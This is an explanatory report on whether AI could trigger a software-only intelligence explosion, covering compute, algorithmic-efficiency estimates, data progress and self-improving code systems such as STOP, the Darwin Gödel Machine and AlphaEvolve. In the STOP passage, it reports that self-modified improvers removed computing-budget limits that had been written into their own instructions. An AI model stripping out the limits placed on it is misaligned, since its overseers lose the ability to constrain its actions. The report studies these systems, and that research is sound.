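# Intelligence Explosion Through Software Alone: Self-Improving AI Without New Hardware

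## What is a software-only intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI software, and AI progress speeds up dramatically without additional computer chips. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about whether it could happen. The idea of machines that design better machines is about sixty years old, but it has recently become a practical question because AI systems now do much of the programming needed to build their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The leading companies aim to automate the rest of the research.

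### How companies make and run an AI model

The systems in question are mostly large language models. Such a model consists of a huge file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train the model by feeding it text, much of it from the internet, while a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training then makes the model useful. In one common method, the model attempts math or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with several of the recent gains in coding and math.

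Once training ends, the company can run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. For long jobs, developers use a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly.

All of this uses compute, meaning the calculations that a stock of chips can perform. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final weights, which can take three months or more. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for the company's own research. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas. For example, a researcher who suspects that a change to the training method would help might train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare them. The final training run can use far less compute than the experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate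 that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

The chips that answer customers' questions, known as inference compute, could run AI researchers instead. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough of this compute to run about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI could generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on research tasks of up to eight hours. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

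Software here means everything that makes AI better except more compute. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, include the model's structure, training methods, training data and scaffold. Researchers usually measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the same result takes half the compute, A has doubled. By one simple measure, the compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, A rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

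Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency without buying chips can train a model that would previously have taken twice as many chips, or it can train a model as good as its old one more cheaply. Capability is harder to measure than efficiency. One attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

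### Good's argument and its missing step

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

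Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes two parts of the passage that shorter quotations omit. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

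Good's argument has a gap, because repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion. As Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good relies on one AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on. Suppose that a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better again, then 2.5%, with the gain halving every time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If instead every successor is 10% better but takes twice as long to design as the one before, improvement continues at an ever slower rate.

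Good's argument for an explosion also needs the premise that a machine able to design better machines will do so ever faster. In the passage, he used the word "unquestionably" but gave no argument for this premise. Cunningham and colleagues object to it because ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or the work may have to wait for something that AI cannot speed up. The outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to overcome these obstacles, which economists describe with a growth equation.

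### What improves itself?

Good described a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make the next ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase in his writings in the 2000s and may have coined it. It suggests a single program that rewrites its own source code and restarts as a more intelligent version.

Today's language models fit that picture badly. Most of a model's ability lies in its weights, and nobody knows how to edit billions of numbers by hand to make a model generally more capable. A company that uses AI to improve AI instead has many copies of its current model write training code, prepare data and run experiments, usually under human direction. A new training run then produces a separate model with new weights, which the company puts to work on the research. Ord counts both an AI that improves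 its own files and an AI that builds a new system as recursive self-improvement. He also includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Someone using this broad definition can truthfully report that recursive self-improvement has begun without implying that an explosion is near.

Other writers define the phrase differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that some would apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, while two Anthropic authors recently reserved it for a technology that has fully automated the process. In *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity calls the first idea "weak recursion" and the second "strong recursion." Weak recursion is ordinary. For example, smiths use iron to make more iron, and railways carry the materials for more railways. Strong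 recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The OpenAI employee accepts this as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, and suspects that people still specified most of the tasks. Outsiders can check only part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

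Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In current practice, it is probably the whole research operation: the models, training code, data, tests and, for now, staff. He doubts that such an operation could run without outside direction. Because copies of one model share the same training, he expects them to converge on the same ideas, much as a microphone near its own loudspeaker produces a howl. This analogy can't settle whether the loop would fail, but it does show that the system needs a signal of which changes are improvements. Automatic tests provide that signal well for code, but it is less clear what would provide it for choosing a research direction.

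AI research would be fully automated if AI could do every task that human researchers do in building AI, from choosing the questions to testing the finished system. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because an all-AI research staff could still run short of good ideas or of compute to test them.

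### Software, chips and money

Better AI can lead to still better AI by three routes. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods. In the hardware loop, they help design and manufacture chips, and better or more plentiful chips then train and run better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises the revenue of a company or the output of a whole economy, and some of the proceeds pay for more chips.

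Software is the fastest of these because an improved program can start running almost at once. Suppose AI researchers find a way to run their own model with half the computing power. Once the company installs the new version, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them, a cycle that Chan and colleagues estimate takes years. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the software loop could play out in months, while the loops through chips and robots might take five to twenty years.

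A software improvement can be installed almost at once, but finding one takes experiments, and some improvements take effect only after a new training run. This is why few people now expect an explosion overnight. Although the software loop could run faster than the chip loop, 80,000 Hours considers the chip loop better supported by evidence, because AI companies already expand their computing power three- or fourfold a year while their revenue grows four- or fivefold.

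Sceptics have often replied to Good that nobody could build better chips fast enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson address this objection by asking whether progress could still accelerate if the chips stayed exactly as they are once AI can do all AI research. They expect hardware growth to continue in reality, and point out that this would make an explosion more likely. The question also matters for policy because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and a company could evade such controls if its AI improved rapidly on the chips it already owned.

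### Three meanings of "explosion"

Two of the main papers of 2026 use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things, and one also defines a weaker condition that readers easily mistake for either.

| Source | Term | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI's own contribution compresses years of AI progress into months or less |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute |
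| Cunningham and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Algorithmic efficiency would meet this definition if it doubled in six months, then five, then four, with the same chips and the same human staff. Doubling every six months indefinitely would not, because that is ordinary exponential growth. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense, but it is not sufficient, because it could be too gradual for anyone to notice for years or could stop early. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress.

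Certain equations reach infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and modellers generally expect their equations to stop matching reality before the date when they would reach infinity. He also shows that growth can accelerate forever and still be finite on every date, so evidence of acceleration is not evidence for this third, much stronger claim.

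This report uses "software intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI's own software research, with no added hardware. At ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The definition has no sharp threshold, and Chan and colleagues concede that they have not yet found a precise test for it. The definition's advantage is that it describes something that could happen and that people would have reason to care about.

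The definition also leaves open what counts as progress. Many of the mathematical models track only efficiency, so they describe a growing number of AI workers whose intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but much more slowly at the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

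## How can AI get better on the same machines?

A company that cannot buy more chips can still improve its AI by changing how it pretrains its models, how it trains them afterwards, what data it uses, how efficiently it runs the finished models, or what scaffold it builds around them. How soon its AI researchers benefit depends on which of these it changes.

### Where the improvements come from

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For a given number of calculations, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Developers used to follow a rule that favoured large models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that smaller models trained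 on more text gave better predictions for the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that the new ratio of text to weights cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four in the largest training runs of the time. They attribute a bigger saving, about sevenfold (with a 95% interval from 3 to 46), to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. A developer has to pretrain a new model to benefit from either change.

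Post-training starts from an existing model, so it can produce gains sooner. One technique, reinforcement learning, trains the model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers used it in 2024 to make the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists an estimate that early reasoning models needed about a tenth of the training compute to reach the same scores on science and math benchmarks. The technique works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks it began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some of the problems on their own.

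Better data can also make a model more capable for the same compute. The makers of recent public collections of web text train a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, to predict which pages will improve a model, and discard the rest. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model. In a related technique called distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute, according to Ho (2026). The 3% excludes the compute Google used for BERT. Distillation is also a poor way to surpass the best existing model, because someone has to train the large model first. A company can prepare new data while its current model is in use, but the benefit comes only with the next training run.

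Running a model more efficiently is a separate problem from training it. To produce each new token, a transformer uses intermediate results that it has stored for all the earlier ones. With a long document, these fill the chip's memory and leave most of its processing power idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces one solution to 2019, when multi-query attention made parallel parts of the network share their stored results. This made long texts practical but lowered the quality of the output, and later variants recovered most of the loss. Developers normally have to build such a change into a model during training. FlashAttention, however, performs the original calculation in an order that moves less data around the chip. It gives the same answers, so engineers can add it to an existing model immediately. Such gains are limited, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because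 code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change because it is an ordinary program. For example, a scaffold can request ten versions of a piece of code, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. The company can use this scaffold the day it is written, without changing the weights. However, ten versions take about ten times as much inference compute as one, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer AI researchers. The scaffold then helps only if the better code is worth more than the work those researchers would have done.

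### From efficiency to research labour

Suppose a company's chips can run AI systems equivalent to 10,000 human researchers. If someone halves the compute needed to run the model, the same chips can run the equivalent of 20,000.

The company could also keep the number at 10,000 and run each copy twice as fast, so that two weeks of thinking takes one week. Or it could switch to a more able model that needs twice as much computing power, and have 10,000 better researchers. The best choice depends on the work. Extra copies help when the company can divide a job into parts, such as checking a thousand files for errors. Faster copies help when each step depends on the one before, but the company can't always choose speed. Using less memory, for example, may let a chip run more copies without making any of them faster. If a problem is too hard for the current model, a more able one may be the only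 thing that helps.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining the number of copies and their ability into a number of effective researchers. They multiply the inference compute used for research by C^γ, where C is the model's capability and γ (gamma) is how much capability matters relative to the number of copies. If C is the exponential of the model's ECI score, estimates of γ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. One extra ECI point would then be worth 16% to 35% more copies, so 10,000 researchers would become equivalent to 11,600 to 13,500. Doubling the number of effective researchers would take roughly two to five points. These figures are shaky because γ comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

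Reducing the compute needed to train a model doesn't always let a company run more AI researchers. The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on its size and hardly on the amount of text used to train it. Suppose a better recipe produces an equally capable model with half the weights and half the text. Training then takes a quarter of the compute, and because the model is half the size, the same chips can run about 20,000 researchers instead of 10,000. If the recipe instead needs a quarter of the text but a model of the same size, training compute falls by the same amount, but the company can still run only 10,000 researchers. A statistical analysis by Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the efficiency gains to needing less text. Ho (2026) now calls that weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

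Nearly all published estimates of software progress concern training, so they do not directly show how fast an AI workforce would grow on fixed chips.

### Measuring by remainder

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually measure how much AI capability has risen, estimate how much of the rise the extra compute would have produced with the old methods, and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by more workers and capital and therefore attribute to productivity.

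For example, suppose a new model used four times as much training compute as an old one, and matching it with the old methods would have taken twelve times the old model's compute. The estimated gain from software is then a factor of three. But companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, so the fourfold figure may be wrong. If the new model actually used eight times as much, the estimate falls to 1.5.

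The remainder credited to better methods also includes any error in the compute estimate and any cause of progress the researchers left out. For example, a model will look more efficient than it is if it was trained on questions resembling the benchmark, or if it was distilled from a larger model whose training compute wasn't counted. Compute and methods have also improved together for a decade, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

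The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a level of capability and plot how much compute successive models needed to reach it. With few models on the plot, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute (Ho, 2026). If that drop were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

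### How fast is software progress?

The estimate that other researchers have used most is now mainly of historical interest. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well they predicted standard samples of text, including Wikipedia articles. They started from an equation that gives a model's prediction error L from its size and training data:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

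The constants a, b, α and β are fitted to the data. To represent software progress, the formula makes N and D count for more each year, as if later models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly three each year. This estimate covers only pretraining.

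A cruder check is to look at the compute needed to match a single model, GPT-2. That amount has fallen 700-fold in the seven years since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate requires fewer statistical assumptions, but GPT-2 was small and weak by today's standards, and the estimate leaves out everything developers have learned about post-training.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress comes from software. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because training methods were almost constant within each family. Compute explained only part of the growth in time horizons since 2019, and the rest implied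 software progress of about 3.5x a year. The paper's forecasts assume that compute is the only input to research. This rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so the forecasts are not evidence against one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with a broader measure of capability. It combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model, the technique behind the ECI. In three families of Llama models, each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit of its natural logarithm) added 0.168 to the score on average. Among the best models, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168)). The best scores rose by 0.55 a year, so on these figures a little over half of the progress would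 have happened with no increase in training compute.

That calculation is very sensitive to the estimate of how much compute improves capability. The lower that estimate, the larger the share of progress attributed to software. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold software progress a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues (2025) could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much, but kept it in the average because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

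Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this evidence and guessed that software improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he joked that his answer might vary from day to day.

| Estimate | Part of training | Measure of capability | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 target, from Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining | Predicting text as well as GPT-2 | 2.5 times | None given |
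| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | Predicting standard texts | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Length of tasks | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho (2026) | All training | Judgement from several studies | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges come from Ho's 2026 review, which gives an 80% interval for his own estimate and 95% intervals for the others. They overlap so much that the studies do not really contradict each other, but the central estimates imply very different growth. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles in about seven and a half months and grows about 2,000-fold in seven years. If it grows tenfold each year, it doubles in under four months and grows ten-million-fold over the same period.

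Part of the gap comes from post-training. The only public figure for its yearly rate is an informal estimate of threefold in Anthropic's safety policy. Multiplying that by the threefold rate for pretraining gives ninefold, which is close to Ho's guess, but the match is weak evidence because the policy gives no reasoning for its estimate. The scale of the models matters too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The recent estimates may also be higher partly because progress sped up after 2023, which Ho thinks is possible.

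Another problem is that the 2024 study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Ho (2026) reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls it a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper. Ho still believes that software improves several-fold each year, because different methods support that estimate. A direct comparison also supports it, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year.

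### Is it mostly better data?

If software efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would have increased about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Yet the two models are fairly similar in design, which raises the question of where such a large gain could have come from.

Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Forecasters use "algorithmic" for all AI progress that compute doesn't explain. His best example is Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included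 vast amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions.

AI companies' spending fits this account. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, at about $1 billion each. Most of that apparently comes from AI developers. The money pays doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. It also pays for detailed copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise.

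Millidge says he relies mainly on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change helps more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment. The experimenters took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

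This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used 10^19 calculations, about a millionth of what the leading models used in 2024. Small models have little capacity to spare, so removing poor text helps them more than it would help large ones. The experiment also captures little of the benefit of inventions that mainly make very large training runs possible. It measured total progress of just 1.57 times a year, well below the other estimates, and left out post-training, synthetic data and new material from human experts.

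Data less clearly explains the older threefold estimate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted fixed samples of ordinary text, and practice on math problems should not improve those predictions much. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Ho (2026) accepts that data probably accounts for most recent progress, but is not sure that this fits the measurements, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid gains.

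Data counts as software in the definition of a software intelligence explosion, so Millidge's argument does not rule one out, though it does change the work that AI researchers would have to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in the article on Patel's website, notes that automated researchers could improve pretraining data by training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever works. But such filtering only selects from a finite stock of web pages, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to give a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about post-training data, because AI systems could help design the simulated environments in which other models practise. Millidge is more pessimistic about this approach. He thinks that if developers must pay experts to cover every skill, today's models still lack the general ability to learn, and progress this way will be slow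 and very expensive.

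## What have programs that improve programs achieved so far?

Ordinary code is among the easiest parts of an AI company's software for AI to improve, because a computer can run the new version and measure the result. Researchers have built several programs that improve code this way, including some that rewrite their own. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models, and in its first rigorous version, the program had to prove that a change would help before making it.

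### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine has a complete description of its own code, and its goal is to maximize a numerical score. While it works on ordinary tasks, it searches for a mathematical proof that a particular rewrite would give a higher expected score than continuing with the current code. When it finds a proof, it makes the change. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls this the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

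The need for proof kept the Gödel machine from practical use. Suppose a coding agent (a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code) considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Nobody knows how to prove that the tool would help, because that depends on the tasks people will later give the agent and on how the model reacts to the tool, which in turn depends on billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for a different setup can even confuse an agent.

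Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and every proposed rewrite, whether the rewrite is an improvement. Proofs may still be possible in particular cases, but a Gödel machine has to skip any change it can't prove is helpful, and that includes most of the helpful changes to a language model.

### Testing instead of proof

Later systems make a change and then measure whether it helped. They no longer guarantee that a change is an improvement, because a new version may score better by luck or only on the tasks in the test.

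Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is itself a piece of code, they could run it on itself:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here L is the language model, I_{t−1} is the current improver, and û is an improver's score, the average quality of the solutions it finds on a set of practice tasks. The current improver prompts the model for better improvers, tests them on the practice tasks and returns the best. The new improver then repeats the process.

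In the main practice task, a solution had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabelled. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, average scores on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. One improver also beat the original on five tasks it had never practised. It scored 75% on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, compared with the original's 21%, but gained less than two percentage points on an assignment problem.

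With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made the improvers worse. The language model's weights did not change in any of these experiments, so Zelikman and colleagues say their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement. They also found that some limits had to stay outside the code being revised, because when they wrote the limits on computing budgets into the improver's instructions, later versions removed those limits.

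The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies self-modification to a complete coding agent. It began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have the parent examine the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
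3. Test the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score on the 50 tasks used for selection rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. A difference like this is normal when a search picks the best of many noisy scores.

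The changes were fairly ordinary. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and let a model choose the best. The final agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as well as the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would have improved the agent further.

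In one comparison run, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the self-modified agents had become better at modifying agents. In another comparison, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back all the later ones. With the full archive, the line of agents leading to the best agent twice dropped below a parent's score and later recovered.

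The weights stayed fixed here too, as did the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents. However, the improved scaffold also worked with other models. When the experimenters replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. The newer model clearly outperformed its predecessor, but only in the improved scaffold.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also change the procedure that modifies them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by looking at whole family lines, while Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang nevertheless conclude from their review that most self-improvement loops soon level off, and that no deployed system has convincingly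 improved its own capacity to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison runs provide some evidence of such an improvement, but only from a small experiment of 80 steps.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing costs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves other programs instead of itself. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter some of the better ones. The evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the population. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also tries to keep the programs varied, for example by evolving separate groups side by side.

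*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Two results affected Google's own costs. AlphaEvolve found a 23% speed-up for an important kernel (a small program that runs a frequent calculation on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models, and a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute. These are Google's figures, as reported by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*.

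AlphaEvolve comes closer to a software loop than the coding agents do, because Gemini models power it and a faster kernel helps Google train later Gemini models. AlphaEvolve does not change model weights directly, but its results can affect the next model's weights through training.

The gains were small, though. If the kernel took up 5% of a training run's time, for example, making it 23% faster would shorten the run by about 1%. Researchers have estimated that the software efficiency of pretraining triples every year, and at that rate it rises by 0.7% in a little over two days. Saving 0.7% of Google's compute is worth a lot of money, but it would barely change the pace of AI progress.

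People also did more of the work than the description of the algorithm suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months refining what they asked for, because they discovered some constraints on a valid solution only as they worked.

A few systems do change the weights. TTT-Discover (January 2026) keeps training a language model while the model works on a problem. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it produced a kernel for the protein-folding program AlphaFold that was over 15% faster than the best human versions. The result is impressive, but it covers one piece of code and doesn't show that the model became better at AI research in general.

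### AI agents on AI research

Companies now test whether their models can do parts of AI research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the average speed-up was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

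Anthropic warns that these figures do not represent real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code companies use for their largest training runs presumably leaves much less room.

In July 2026 METR reported a test on code from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight chips as quickly as possible. Contestants have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR asked two of the most successful contestants how long their improvements had taken, and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each 1% speed-up.

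METR then had six models work autonomously on improving the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gain when it measured their results again. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the rate METR estimated for people, $10,000 spent on human work would have gained about 4%.

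The agents were better value than people at small budgets. METR estimated what it calls an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The estimates are very sensitive to the assumed human costs. If people could gain 1% for $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160. METR also thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

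The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' changes good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected others because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact finishing line to be useful elsewhere.

Both tests give the agent a number to improve, and so did a more ambitious Anthropic project that tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 combined hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

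In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the kind of data a model receives has changed since training. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chips for experiments to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

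The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

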